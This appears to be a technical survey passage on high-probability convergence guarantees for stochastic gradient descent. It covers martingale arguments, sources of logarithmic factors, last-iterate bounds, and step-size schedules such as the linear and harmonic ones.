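When ψ(x) = ‖x‖²/2, the method is ordinary SGD and the divergence D_ψ(x, y) is ‖x − y‖²/2. We write B_t for D_ψ(x*, x_t), so B_1 = R²/2 in this case.

Multiplying the basic inequality for one step by η_t gives

η_t(f(x_t) − f(x*)) − η_t²G² + B_{t+1} − B_t ≤ η_t⟨ξ_t, x* − x_t⟩ + η_t²‖ξ_t‖²

Let Q_t be the left-hand side. To control it, we need the exponential moment of both noise terms together. Liu and colleagues prove that if ξ has mean zero and norm constant σ, then for every vector u and every b between 0 and 1/(2σ)

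E[exp(⟨u, ξ⟩ + b²‖ξ‖²)] ≤ exp(3σ²(‖u‖² + b²))

Multiply the inequality for Q_t by a weight w_t > 0 and apply this lemma with u = w_tη_t(x* − x_t) and b² = w_tη_t². This requires w_tη_t² ≤ 1/(4σ²). Since ‖x* − x_t‖² ≤ 2B_t, the result is

E[exp(w_tQ_t) | past] ≤ exp(6σ²η_t²w_t²B_t + 3σ²w_tη_t²)

The first term in the exponent is where the circularity enters, because B_t is random and has no limit. But B_t is known before step t, so we can subtract the term in advance. Define

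Y_t = w_tQ_t − 6σ²η_t²w_t²B_t

The mean of exp(Y_t) given the past is then at most exp(3σ²w_tη_t²), which doesn't depend on the distance. (Liu and colleagues call this quantity Z_t. The letter Y avoids a clash with the inner products above.)

### Backward induction and Markov's inequality

Let U_t = Y_t + … + Y_T be the sum from step t to the end. The claim is that for every t

E[exp(U_t) | past] ≤ exp( 3σ² Σ_{i≥t} w_iη_i² )

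After the last step no terms are left, and both sides equal 1. If the claim holds from step t + 1 onwards, then given the noise at step t, Y_t is known and the conditional mean of exp(U_t) is at most exp(Y_t) times the bound for the later steps. Averaging over that noise replaces exp(Y_t) with a factor of at most exp(3σ²w_tη_t²), which proves the claim for step t.

At t = 1 this is a bound on the exponential moment of the whole sum. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

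U_1 ≤ 3σ² Σ w_tη_t² + log(1/δ)

It remains to deal with the distance terms that we subtracted. In U_1 the divergence B_t appears with coefficient w_{t−1} from step t − 1 and with coefficient −(w_t + 6σ²η_t²w_t²) from step t. If the weights satisfy

w_t + 6σ²η_t²w_t² ≤ w_{t−1}

then the total coefficient of B_t is never negative for t ≥ 2, and we can drop these terms. What remains is

Σ w_tη_t(f(x_t) − f(x*)) + w_T B_{T+1} ≤ w_0B_1 + (G² + 3σ²) Σ w_tη_t² + log(1/δ)

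The right-hand side contains only the starting divergence and quantities that we choose or know before the run. The weights have to decrease with t, and each decrease offsets the noise from one step.

### Choosing the weights

The sum on the left gives only a weak bound on the later iterates if the weights shrink by a large factor, but with a constant step size η they shrink by at most a factor of 2. To see this, let C = 6σ²η²T, start from w_T = 1/(2C), and choose the earlier weights so that the weight condition holds with equality. Going back one step raises w and lowers 1/w by at most 6σ²η², so over T steps 1/w falls from 2C to no less than C. All the weights therefore lie between 1/(2C) and 1/C, and w_tη² is at most 1/(6σ²T), which is small enough for the lemma.

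Multiplying the last inequality by 2C gives

η Σ (f(x_t) − f(x*)) + B_{T+1} ≤ 2B_1 + 12η²T (G² + σ²(1 + log(1/δ)))

The convex theorem follows by choosing η so that the two terms on the right are equal:

η = √( B_1 / (6(G² + σ²(1 + log(1/δ)))T) )

With probability at least 1 − δ,

(1/T) Σ (f(x_t) − f(x*)) ≤ 4√6 · √( B_1(G² + σ²(1 + log(1/δ))) / T )

and B_{T+1} ≤ 4B_1. With B_1 = R²/2 this is the formula from the first section. The final divergence is at most four times its starting value, so in the Euclidean case the run ends within 2R of x*.

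With the same step-by-step bound, we also get that the iterates stay within 2R of x* at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, for the same step size and δ. The product of the factors exp(Y_t − 3σ²w_tη²) is a supermartingale, so we can stop it at its first crossing as before. If T is unknown and the step size shrinks like 1/√t, the bound on the divergence grows with log T.

For the running example with T = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the theorem gives a bound of 0.18, about twice the 0.088 obtained by following the run until it strays. The smaller bound relies on the noise never exceeding σ, whereas the theorem allows sub-Gaussian noise.

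### Quadratics and growing noise

The theorem still assumes that f is G-Lipschitz, so it doesn't cover a quadratic on the whole space. Liu and colleagues remove this restriction in their analysis of an accelerated method. They require only that for all x and y

f(y) ≤ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ + G‖y − x‖ + (L/2)‖y − x‖²

Lipschitz functions, smooth functions and their sums satisfy this, and for a quadratic G can be zero. The weighted argument carries over almost unchanged. In the Euclidean case, the final point y_T satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

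f(y_T) − f(x*) ≤ 8LR²/T² + 8√3 · R √( (G² + σ²(1 + log(1/δ))) / T )

The noise assumption still limits where the proof applies. In the least-squares example from the section on sub-Gaussian noise, the noise at x is as large as ‖x − x*‖. The exponent in the lemma would then contain the fourth power of the distance, and the subtracted term, which is proportional to the squared distance, could not cancel it.

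### The non-convex case

For a non-convex, L-smooth f, the argument is simpler. Let Δ_t be the gap between f(x_t) and a lower bound on f. Smoothness limits how much f can rise in one step, and after we write ĝ_t as ∇f(x_t) + ξ_t it gives

η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇f(x_t)‖² + Δ_{t+1} − Δ_t ≤ −η(1 − Lη)⟨∇f(x_t), ξ_t⟩ + (Lη²/2)‖ξ_t‖²

The variance of the inner product depends on ‖∇f(x_t)‖², which has no limit in advance. But the same quantity appears on the left with a positive sign. We multiply by a weight w and apply the lemma. The exponent now contains 3σ²w²η²(1 − Lη)²‖∇f(x_t)‖². With w = 1/(6σ²η) and η ≤ 1/L, this uses up at most half of the gradient term on the left. The weights don't need to decrease, because each step pays for its own noise. The result is, with probability at least 1 − δ,

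Σ ‖∇f(x_t)‖² + 2Δ_{T+1}/η ≤ 2Δ_1/η + 3σ²LηT + 12σ² log(1/δ)

Liu and colleagues set η to the smaller of 1/L and √(Δ_1/(σ²LT)). Dividing by T then gives their theorem:

(1/T) Σ ‖∇f(x_t)‖² ≤ 2Δ_1L/T + 5σ√(Δ_1L/T) + 12σ² log(1/δ)/T

The factor log(1/δ) multiplies only a term of order 1/T. With L = Δ_1 = σ = 1 and T = 10,000, the part of the bound without δ is 0.0502. Setting δ = 0.01 adds 0.0055, and δ = 10⁻⁶ adds 0.0166. In the earlier bound of Madden and colleagues, log(1/δ) and log T both multiply the main 1/√T term.

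The inequality also limits the loss at the end of the run. If the second choice of η applies, Δ_{T+1} is at most 2.5Δ_1 + 6σ√(Δ_1/(LT)) log(1/δ). In the example this bound is about 2.8 at δ = 0.01, so the theorem allows the loss gap to end well above its starting value of 1.

### Why only one of the step sizes depends on δ

Markov's inequality always contributes log(1/δ) divided by the weight, so a larger weight makes this term smaller. In the non-convex proof the weight is of order 1/(σ²η), since each step cancels its own noise. In the convex proof the contributions of all T steps add up in the weight condition, which limits the weight to order 1/(σ²η²T). After we divide by the other factors, each unit of log(1/δ) adds 12σ²/T to the non-convex bound and 12σ²η to the convex one. The convex term is of order 1/√T, and a smaller η is better when the user wants a small δ.

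The convex inequality holds for any step size. If we choose η = R/√(12(G² + σ²)T) independently of δ, the bound holds for every δ but grows like log(1/δ) rather than √log(1/δ). The table compares the bounds for T = 10,000, with the other constants equal to 1.

| δ | Convex error, step size set for δ | Convex error, one step size for all δ | Non-convex average of ‖∇f(x_t)‖² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.053 |
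| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.056 |
| 0.000001 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.067 |

The last column measures squared gradients, so its size isn't comparable with the errors. It changes little with δ, which is the relevant result. Neither of the last two columns needs a new step size for each δ, so we can integrate over δ to bound the mean. This gives 0.051 for the average squared gradient norm and 0.12 for the convex error, compared with 0.014 from the direct expectation proof.

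## Where do the logarithmic factors come from, and which can be removed?

Requiring high confidence adds only one logarithmic factor to these bounds, log(1/δ), or √log(1/δ) when the bound is of order 1/√T. The others come from the proof, the step sizes or the choice of returned point, and changing these can remove most of them. The table gives the size of each factor for T = 10⁶ and δ = 0.01.

| Source | Factor | Size | Removable? |
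|---|---|---|---|
| One tail event | log(1/δ) | 4.6 | No |
| Union bound over T steps | log(T/δ) | 18.4 | Usually, leaving log(1/δ) |
| A limit that holds at every step at once | log(1/δ) + log log(eT) | 7.3 | No |
| Step sizes c/√t on an unbounded domain | log T | 13.8 | Yes |
| Last iterate under standard step sizes | log T · log(1/δ) | 64 | log T goes if T is known in advance |

### A union bound over the steps

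The Chernoff method gives a factor of log(1/δ) for one event, such as a bound on the noise sum holding at the end of the run. Some proofs need T events to hold, one for each step. A union bound allows each to fail with probability δ/T, which keeps the total failure probability at most δ but turns every log(1/δ) into log(T/δ).

Zhu and colleagues use this to limit the largest noise vector in a run. Under the norm version of the sub-Gaussian assumption, ‖ξ_t‖² exceeds σ²(1 + log(1/δ)) at any one step with probability at most δ. With δ/T in place of δ, a union bound shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

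‖ξ_t‖² ≤ σ² log(eT/δ) for every t ≤ T

For T = 10⁶ and δ = 0.01 this limit is 19.4σ², compared with 5.6σ² for a single step chosen in advance. The limit has to grow with T here. Among a million independent Gaussian variables with norm constant σ, the largest square is typically about 10σ², and it exceeds 14σ² in one run out of a hundred.

The bound becomes loose when a proof uses this maximum to control a sum. Multiplying the maximum by T bounds the squared-noise sum by 19.4Tσ². The exponential-moment argument from the martingale section bounds the sum directly by σ²(T + log(1/δ)), which is about 19 times smaller.

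For smooth, strongly convex f, the bound that Zhu and colleagues prove for Batched SGD contains log T · log(2dT/δ)/T. The second logarithm comes from union bounds over steps and dimensions, and is about 33 when T = d = 10⁶ and δ = 0.01. The first comes from the number of updates. Each update shrinks the initial error by a constant factor that depends on L/μ, so reducing that error to order 1/T takes a number of updates proportional to log T. The T samples are split among those updates, which leaves fewer for each gradient estimate.

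### One inequality for the whole path

Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, often makes the union bound unnecessary. If M_0, M_1, M_2, … is a non-negative supermartingale with a fixed starting value M_0, then for every a > 0

P(M_t ≥ a for some t) ≤ M_0/a

Markov's inequality gives the same bound for a single t chosen in advance. The previous section proved a case of the bound for all t at once by freezing the exponential supermartingale at its first crossing. This showed that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the partial sums S_1, …, S_T of terms between −c and c are all at most c√(2T log(1/δ)). A union bound over the T sums would give c√(2T log(T/δ)), which is exactly twice as large for our T and δ.

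Bounding all the partial sums at once requires no extra logarithmic factor because they are strongly dependent. If S_t is very large at some step, S_{t+1} is almost certainly large too, so the T failure events overlap heavily and a union bound over them is loose. Unusually large noise vectors at different steps overlap little as events, so a union bound loses little when used to bound the largest noise vector.

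The same idea removes log T from proofs that show by induction that the iterates stay near x*. As Liu (2026) describes in *On the Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped Gradient Methods*, such proofs usually assume that the first t iterates lie within a constant multiple of R of x*. They then apply Freedman's inequality to the noise up to step t, with failure probability δ/T, to show that the next iterate does too. The failure probabilities add up to δ over T steps, but log(T/δ) enters the step size and, through it, the final rate.

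Liu instead sets the noise terms to zero once the run has strayed, as in the previous section, and applies the path-wide version of Freedman's inequality just once, with total failure probability δ. When that inequality holds, the induction adds no further chance of failure, so log(1/δ) is the only logarithmic factor in the rate.

### Stopping before the planned end

The limit c√(2T log(1/δ)), which needs no extra factor, is the same for all steps up to T. It is tight near the end of the run but loose near the beginning, where the sums are still small. Someone who may stop early wants a limit of order √t at each t, and this does require an extra factor.

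To see why, fix λ in the exponential supermartingale. Ville's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all t at once,

S_t ≤ λc²t/2 + log(1/δ)/λ

The right-hand side is a straight line in t that touches the curve c√(2t log(1/δ)) at only one point, so we can use a separate line for each doubling of t. We give the line for steps 2^k to 2^{k+1} failure probability δ/((k+1)(k+2)), which sums to δ over all k. This replaces log(1/δ) in the curve with log((k+1)(k+2)/δ). If we choose λ so that each line touches its new curve at the geometric middle of its range, the line stays within 2% of that curve throughout the range. Since k is about log₂ t, the term added to log(1/δ) is of order log log t.

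The table shows the resulting limits on S_t/t, the inner-product term in the error bound on a bounded domain, for σ = D = 1 and δ = 0.01.

| Step t at which the run stops | Limit for that t, fixed in advance | One limit for the path up to T = 10⁶ | Limit valid at every t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.030 | 0.30 | 0.045 |
| 250,000 | 0.0061 | 0.0121 | 0.0092 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 | 0.0047 |

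No proof can remove the log log t entirely. For the sum S_t of t fair ±1 coin flips, S_t/√(2t log log t) comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often, by the law of the iterated logarithm. S_t therefore eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √t with probability one, so someone who watches the run and chooses when to stop could wait until the first limit in the table fails.

Nobody does this on purpose, but a stopping rule can have a similar effect. Aolaritei, Lévy and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Optimal Rates in Stochastic Optimization*, point out that an unusually favourable fluctuation may be exactly what makes a practitioner stop. A bound for a fixed T does not cover that choice. They construct limits that hold at every step at once for strongly convex f, assuming that the user knows μ, a noise scale and a bound on the initial distance. If stochastic gradients never exceed G in length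 and the step size is 1/(μt), their limit on ‖x_{t+1} − x*‖² is at worst of order

(G²/μ²) · (log(1/δ) + log log(et)) / t

The user stops the first time the limit falls below a target ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, this rule either never stops or returns a point that meets the target.

Aolaritei and colleagues save computation by replacing the worst-case G² in their limits with the squared lengths of the gradients the run has produced, plus a smaller correction. This makes the limits about ten times smaller in their experiments, and the resulting rules stop orders of magnitude earlier than horizons computed from fixed-T bounds. Validity at every step would not save computation by itself, because a limit that depended only on t would reach ε at a step the user could work out beforehand, slightly later than the step given by an ordinary fixed-T bound.

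### Step sizes for an unknown horizon

The best constant step size is proportional to 1/√T, which requires knowing T, so the usual substitute is η_t = c/√t. Below, let G² bound the mean of ‖ĝ_t‖² given the past, a bound that covers both the true gradient and the noise.

On an unbounded domain, we multiply the basic inequality for step t by η_t before adding, so that the squared distances still cancel. Averaged over runs, this gives

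Σ η_t E[f(x_t) − f(x*)] ≤ R²/2 + (G²/2) Σ η_t²

With step sizes η_t = c/√t, the sum of η_t² is c²(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T), which is about c² log T. The error bound for the average iterate, weighted by step size, divides this by the sum of the step sizes, about 2c√T, so it is of order log(T)/√T. With R = G = c = 1 and T = 10⁶, the bound is 0.0039, compared with 0.0010 for the best constant step size.

A bounded domain removes this logarithm, because we can then add the inequalities without first multiplying by η_t. The squared distances no longer cancel exactly, but none exceeds D², and they contribute at most D²/(2η_T) in total. The other term, (G²/2) Σ η_t, is of order √T. For D = 1, the bound on the mean error of the plain average is 0.0015.

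Without a bounded domain, a cruder method can handle an unknown T. It runs SGD from x_1 for one step, then again from x_1 for two steps, then four, and so on, each time with the constant step size for that length, and returns the average from the latest finished run. That run always contains more than a quarter of all the steps so far, so the error bound is at most twice what it would be with T known, though each restart discards the earlier work.

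### Why the last iterate costs a logarithm

The bounds so far have been for an average of the iterates. For strongly convex, Lipschitz f, the last iterate has error of order log(T)/T and the suffix average has error of order 1/T, as the first section reported. *Tight analyses for non-smooth stochastic gradient descent* proves high-probability versions of both rates, with an extra factor log(1/δ), for step size 1/(μt) and bounded noise. If f is only convex and Lipschitz on a bounded domain, and the step size is 1/√t, the last iterate has error of order log T · log(1/δ)/√T.

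A short calculation for the mean shows where log T comes from. Take convex f and a constant step size η, and let F_m be the average of f over the last m points, averaged over runs as well. F_T then belongs to the whole path and F_1 to the last iterate. The basic inequality compares the path with x*, but any point already known at the start of the stretch will do. For the last m steps, we use the oldest point of the stretch itself. The initial distance is then zero, and what remains shows that F_m exceeds the mean of f at that oldest point by at most ηG²/2. Dropping the oldest point from the average therefore raises it only a little:

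F_{m−1} ≤ F_m + ηG²/(2(m − 1))

Summing the steps from m = T down to m = 2 gives the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which contributes about (ηG²/2) log T. With R = G = 1, T = 10⁶ and η = 0.001, the bound is 0.0010 for the average and 0.0082 for the last iterate. In a single run, each of these stretches also leaves a noise sum. The generalised Freedman inequality from the previous section controls the combination of these sums, and this step multiplies log T by log(1/δ).

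A better proof can't remove the logarithm, because *Tight analyses* constructs a strongly convex function on a ball in T dimensions for which the last iterate has error at least log(T)/(4T) even without noise. For a million steps, that is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶. The function is a maximum of many pieces, with a kink wherever the path goes. In one dimension, the gradient after a step across a kink sends the next step back. In many dimensions, the new gradient can be almost perpendicular to the last one, so the next step runs into another kink. In the version for functions that are only Lipschitz, the loss rises at each of the T steps.

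That version gives a lower bound of log(T)/(32√T), which is only 0.0004 for T = 10⁶. This is less than the upper bound of 0.0010 for the average, so the result establishes how the error scales with T but doesn't show that an ordinary run loses much accuracy.

Averaging only the last few points does not remove the logarithm. On the strongly convex example, any weighted average of the last k points has error at least log(T/k)/(4T), so averaging the last 1,000 of a million steps removes only half of the logarithm from this lower bound. Removing all of it takes an average over a fixed fraction of the run, such as the last half, but when T is unknown the user can't tell when the last half begins. The weighted average of Harvey and colleagues from the previous section reaches the same rate without needing T, because the user can update it at each step by moving the current average a fraction 2/(t+1)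 of the way towards x_t.

Earlier proofs for the suffix average had a different extra factor, log log T. They controlled the noise martingale at every step, which introduces this factor through the law of the iterated logarithm. *Tight analyses* controls the martingale only where the final bound needs it.

### Step sizes that shrink towards the end

If the user knows T in advance, a different step-size schedule removes the log T factor from the last iterate's bound. *Making the Last Iterate of SGD Information Theoretically Optimal* (2019) gives a procedure for converting one step-size sequence into another, so that the last iterate under the new sequence has the same guarantee as the average iterate under the original.

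A simpler schedule decreases linearly to almost zero: η_t = η(T − t + 1)/T. The calculation with F_m explains why it works. If we weight each point by its step size, dropping the oldest point now raises the average by about 2ηG²/(3T) in all but the shortest stretches. With a constant step size the increase was largest for short stretches, but here the steps near the end are small enough to compensate. The T increases add up to about 2ηG²/3, and the last iterate satisfies, up to lower-order terms,

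E[f(x_T) − f(x*)] ≤ R²/(ηT) + ηG²

With η = R/(G√T) this is 2GR/√T, or 0.0020 in the example, compared with 0.0082 for the constant step size.

For single runs, *Revisiting the Last-Iterate Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2023) proves one high-probability bound under sub-Gaussian noise that also covers unbounded domains, and obtains rates for different cases by putting in different step sizes. Liu combines the linear schedule with the single-event induction described above. His method also shortens any stochastic gradient above a set length, so it needs only a variance bound on the noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, the last iterate for convex, G-Lipschitz f has error of order

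GR/√T + σR √(log(1/δ)/T) + GR log(1/δ)/T

where G again bounds the true gradient. Neither log T nor the product of two logarithms remains. For strongly convex f, Liu uses steps of order 1/(μt) in the first half of the run and linearly decreasing ones in the second, and the leading term is of order σ² log(1/δ)/(μT).

*Tight analyses* left open whether the product log T · log(1/δ) could become a sum for the standard step sizes. Its lower bounds in the strongly convex case are consistent with log T + log(1/δ). In our example this sum is 18.4, while the product in the upper bound is 64.

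### The last iterate when T is unknown

The linear schedule works because the steps become small just before the run ends, which requires knowing the run length T in advance. *Making the Last Iterate of SGD Information Theoretically Optimal* conjectured that no step sizes chosen without knowing T give the best possible rate for the last iterate. Kornowski and Shamir (2026) prove this for convex Lipschitz functions, even without noise, in *Gradient Descent's Last Iterate is Often (slightly) Suboptimal*. The best rate that a schedule chosen without knowing T can guarantee at every step is of order DG√(log(T)/T).

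The proof starts from two lower bounds on the worst-case error, stated here for G = 1 and D = 2. First, the user might stop right after a long step has carried the point past a kink, so the error after step t is at least the smaller of that step's size and 1. Second, if the steps are all short, the run can't get far enough, so the error is also at least 1/(4e²) divided by the sum of the step sizes so far, once that sum is at least 1/2. Together these bounds force the step sizes to stay close to 1/√t most of the time, and an extension of the construction in *Tight analyses* then applies.

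Kornowski and Shamir also give a schedule that attains the rate, with steps slightly shorter than usual:

η_t = D / (G √((t+1)(1 + log(t+1)))), counting steps from t = 0

For D = G = 1 and a million steps, their bound on the mean error is 0.012, and the older bound for step sizes D/(G√(t+1)) is 0.032. The bound for the plain average on the same kind of domain is 0.0015. Judging by these bounds, a user who wants to be able to stop at any time does better to keep the average.

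The lower bound requires many dimensions. In one dimension, whether the logarithm can be removed depends on the noise. *The Cost of an Unknown Horizon for the Last Iterate* (2026) reports that constant step sizes tuned to T are enough to remove it for the last iterate if the noise at each step is drawn independently from the same distribution, but not otherwise. *New Bounds for the Last Iterate of the Stochastic subGradient Method* (2026) proves that under only a bounded-variance assumption, the logarithm is unavoidable for standard step sizes even in one dimension.

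For strongly convex f that need not be smooth, *Tight analyses* recalls a similar result, that when there is noise and T isn't known in advance, no step sizes give the last iterate an expected error of order 1/T at every T. Ye (2026), in *High-Probability Last-Iterate Guarantees for Two-Point Gaussian Zeroth-Order Stochastic Gradient Descent*, credits Liu and Zhou with a high-probability rate of log(T)/T when f is also smooth and the noise is sub-Gaussian, without needing to know T in advance.

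### The logarithm that stays

No algorithm can remove the factor log(1/δ). Carmon and Hinder prove this for convex Lipschitz functions using a biased coin that decides whether each sample is the function G|x − R| or G|x + R|. One of the two has probability (1 + ε)/2, but the algorithm doesn't know which. If the first is more likely, the average f has its minimum at R, and every point x ≤ 0 has an error of at least εGR. If the second is more likely, the minimum is at −R, and the same bound holds for every x ≥ 0. An algorithm that reliably returns a point with error below εGR therefore also reliably identifies the more likely function.

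T flips can mislead about the bias with probability roughly exp(−CTε²) for some constant C. This probability stays above δ as long as ε is below a multiple of √(log(1/δ)/T), and the error is then at least εGR with probability at least δ. Carmon and Hinder make the argument exact by counting information. They let the bias favour the first function with probability only 2δ. Each flip then reveals at most 8δε² units of information about which case holds, measured in natural logarithms, while a reliable answer needs an amount of order δ log(1/δ). For δ ≤ 1/5 and T large enough to keep ε below 1/2, the result is

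ε = √( log((1 − 2δ)/(2δ)) / (8T) )

For T = 10⁶ this is 0.0007 at δ = 0.01 and 0.0013 at δ = 10⁻⁶. So for every algorithm there is a problem of this kind on which its error is at least 0.0007GR with probability at least 0.01. This holds even if the algorithm uses the whole sample function at each step, not just its gradient.

The same coins give a lower bound for strongly convex f. Let z be 1 or −1 according to the flip, and let the loss be (x − z)²/2. The minimum is at ε or −ε, depending on the coin, and a point on the wrong side of zero has an error of at least ε²/2. With the same ε, every algorithm therefore has an error of at least log((1 − 2δ)/(2δ))/(16T) with probability at least δ for at least one of the coins. The log(1/δ) appears without a square root because the error is quadratic in the distance to the minimum.

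*Tight analyses* studies SGD on this loss with a fair coin. With step size 1/t and x_1 = 0, the last iterate is the average of the T flips. After a million steps the mean error is 5 × 10⁻⁷. The error exceeds 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ (about 7 times the mean) in one run out of a hundred, and 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ (about 24 times the mean) in one run out of a million.

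## Is the algorithm with the best average also the safest in one run?

The algorithm with the best average is not always the safest in one run. For convex objectives under sub-Gaussian noise, the step sizes that minimise the expected error are not the ones that make a large error least likely. Not knowing the distance to the optimum also weakens guarantees for a single run less than it weakens guarantees on the average.

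### The failure exponent

Van Parys counts a run as a failure if its suboptimality is at least ε, and asks how fast the probability of failure can fall as T grows. He keeps ε fixed because the finite data in a learning problem limits the accuracy worth pursuing. He takes the worst case over all convex, G-Lipschitz f with a minimiser within R of the starting point, and over all noise that satisfies the directional sub-Gaussian condition with constant s. The failure exponent is minus the logarithm of this worst-case probability, so an exponent of 13.8 means a failure probability of 10⁻⁶.

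When SGD uses predetermined step sizes η_t and returns the plain average of its points, the stochastic gradient at step t affects every later point. It therefore enters the average with a weight a_t, which is η_t times the fraction of averaged points that come after step t. A is the sum of these weights, and S is the sum of their squares.

A one-dimensional example gives a limit on the exponent. Let f(x) = β|x − x*|, with x* at distance R from the start, and let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation s. The true gradients can move the average towards x* by at most βA, and the noise moves it by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation s√S. The run fails if the average ends ε/β or more short of x*, which happens whenever the noise pushes it back by at least ε/β + βA − R. The slope β = √(ε/A) makes this push as small as possible, namely 2√(εA) − R. If that is positive and the slope is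 at most G, the failure exponent is, to leading order, at most

(2√(εA) − R)² / (2s²S)

### What different step sizes achieve

For a given A, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that S is at least A²/T, with equality when all the weights are equal. Putting S = A²/T into the limit and choosing the best A gives A = R²/ε and an exponent of

ε²T / (2R²s²)

The ideal schedule therefore gives every gradient the same weight in the returned average.

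With constant steps, a late step affects few of the averaged points, so the weights fall linearly to zero and S is 4/3 of A²/T. Van Parys proves that the exponent is then at most 3/4 of the optimum, whatever the step size. Setting the bound in Liu and colleagues' theorem equal to ε gives the constant step 2R²/(εT). For that step, van Parys proves an exponent of at least a quarter of the optimum, six times what their bound implies.

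The constant step chosen for the mean error, R/√((G² + ds²)T), does worse in long runs, where the exponent in its failure probability grows only like √T. With this step, the noise spreads the average of the iterates by a distance that doesn't shrink with T. On a steep function the gradient pulls the iterates back, but when the slope is of order T^(−1/4) the pull is too weak, and a rare push from the noise is enough to cause failure. Steps proportional to 1/√t, the usual choice when T is unknown, lose a further factor of log T.

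Van Parys's harmonic schedule compensates for the shrinking influence of late steps by making them longer. Counting steps from t = 0, it is

η_t = R² / (ε(T + m − t)), where m is √(2T) rounded up

The weights a_t are then nearly equal except in roughly the last √T steps, where m keeps the step sizes from growing too large. He proves that the exponent reaches ε²T/(2R²s²) to leading order for all noise in the class. Like Liu and colleagues, he uses an exponential supermartingale with decreasing weights on the squared distance, but his weights follow a recursion that cancels the noise term exactly. The schedule requires R, ε and T, but not s, G or δ.

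The harmonic schedule needs 2R²s² log(1/δ)/ε² steps, to leading order, to guarantee accuracy ε with failure probability at most δ. With R = s = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, that is 2 × 13.8/0.01, or about 2,800 steps. The table compares this with the leading-order minimum for constant step sizes, and its last column assumes G = d = 1.

| δ | Harmonic schedule | Best constant step, at least | Constant step tuned for the mean, at least |
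|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 920 | 1,230 | 1,260 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2,800 | 3,700 | 4,900 |
| 10⁻¹² | 5,500 | 7,400 | 13,300 |

At δ = 0.01, the step size tuned for the mean needs only about a third more iterations than the optimal step size, and the difference becomes large only when δ is very small.

The counts in the table leave out lower-order terms, which are not small at these run lengths. With these terms included, the theorem for the harmonic schedule guarantees δ = 10⁻⁶ only after about 4,100 steps. Van Parys simulated the one-dimensional example with 4 million runs per setting. The harmonic schedule's failure probability fell at close to the predicted rate, while those of the two constant schedules fell more slowly and stayed close to each other.

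### Why no algorithm can do better

The argument with the weights covers only SGD with predetermined steps. An algorithm could also adapt its steps to the gradients it receives, or combine those gradients in some other way. To cover every algorithm, van Parys uses a change of measure, which compares the real noise with a fictitious noise that makes the problem impossible to solve.

Two mirrored functions with slope ε/R have their minima at distance R from the starting point, one to the right and the other to the left. An algorithm succeeds on the first only if it returns a point strictly between 0 and 2R to the right of the start, and on the second only if it returns a point in the matching interval on the left. These intervals don't overlap, so no single point succeeds on both.

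Suppose the noise at every step had a mean equal to the negative of the true gradient. The algorithm would receive only zero-mean noise, with the same distribution for both functions, so it would fail on at least one of them with probability at least 1/2.

Real noise has mean zero, but by chance it can look like the fictitious noise. For Gaussian noise we can calculate how unlikely this is. Shifting the mean by ε/R changes the log-likelihood of one draw by (ε/R)²/(2s²) on average, and over T steps the total is K = ε²T/(2R²s²), with a standard deviation of √(2K). By Chebyshev's inequality, the total exceeds K + √(6K) with probability at most 1/3 under the fictitious noise. The run therefore fails without exceeding this total with probability at least 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Going back to the real noise reduces the probability of this event by a factor of at most exp(K + √(6K)), so

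P(failure) ≥ (1/6) exp(−K − √(6K))

The leading term K is the exponent of the harmonic schedule, so no algorithm can improve on that schedule to leading order. For the example with δ = 10⁻⁶, the full inequality gives a lower bound of only about 1,200 steps, while the harmonic schedule provably needs at most 4,100. The true minimum lies between the two.

A similar idea applies when the run length T stays fixed and the noise level s shrinks to zero. The failure exponent of a deterministic algorithm then approaches Λ²/(2s²), where Λ² is the smallest sum of squared gradient errors that an opponent could use to make the algorithm fail. Van Parys notes that a schedule built to resist such an opponent also has steps that grow harmonically.

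### What the harmonic schedule costs on average

The harmonic schedule's reliability comes with a worse mean error. On a function with slope ε/(2R) and its minimum at distance R, the schedule leaves an error of at least ε/4 even without noise, however large T is. The weights add up to at most R²/ε, so the gradients can move the average at most halfway to the minimum. For ε = 0.1, the worst-case mean error therefore never falls below 0.025. With R = G = s = d = 1, the constant step tuned for the mean has a mean error of at most 0.0014 after a million steps.

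The same conflict arises with other predetermined schedules. On a function with slope R/(2A), the mean error is at least R²/(4A), so a small mean error requires a large A. But the limit on the exponent is at most 2εT/(s²A), so a large A makes failures more likely. A schedule that reaches a fraction κ of the best exponent therefore has a worst-case mean error of at least κε/16 at every T.

The conflict is much milder if the user fixes δ and lets the accuracy improve with T. The best ε is then Rs√(2 log(1/δ)/T) to leading order, and the sum of weights R²/ε grows like √T, as it does for the step tuned for the mean. The step tuned for a single run is smaller than the step tuned for the mean by a factor of order √log(1/δ). The step size in the theorem of Liu and colleagues depends on δ in the same way.

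### When the distance to the optimum is unknown

All these step sizes depend on R, which users rarely know. Carmon and Hinder use the "price of adaptivity" to measure how much not knowing R increases the error. If R lies between 1 and ρ and stochastic gradients never exceed G in length, this price is the largest ratio, over all such R, of the algorithm's worst-case error to the smallest worst-case error achievable by an algorithm that knows R. For plain SGD with a single step size for all R, the standard bound on the mean error gives a price of adaptivity of order √ρ, or about 1,000 for ρ = 10⁶.

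Better algorithms have a much smaller penalty, but the smallest achievable penalty depends on the criterion. For the expected error, it is of order √(log ρ), which an algorithm by McMahan and Orabona attains. For the (1 − δ)-quantile with δ fixed, the penalty need only grow like a power of log log ρ. As ρ increases from 10³ to 10¹², √(log ρ) rises from 2.6 to 5.3 and √(log log ρ) from 1.4 to 1.8.

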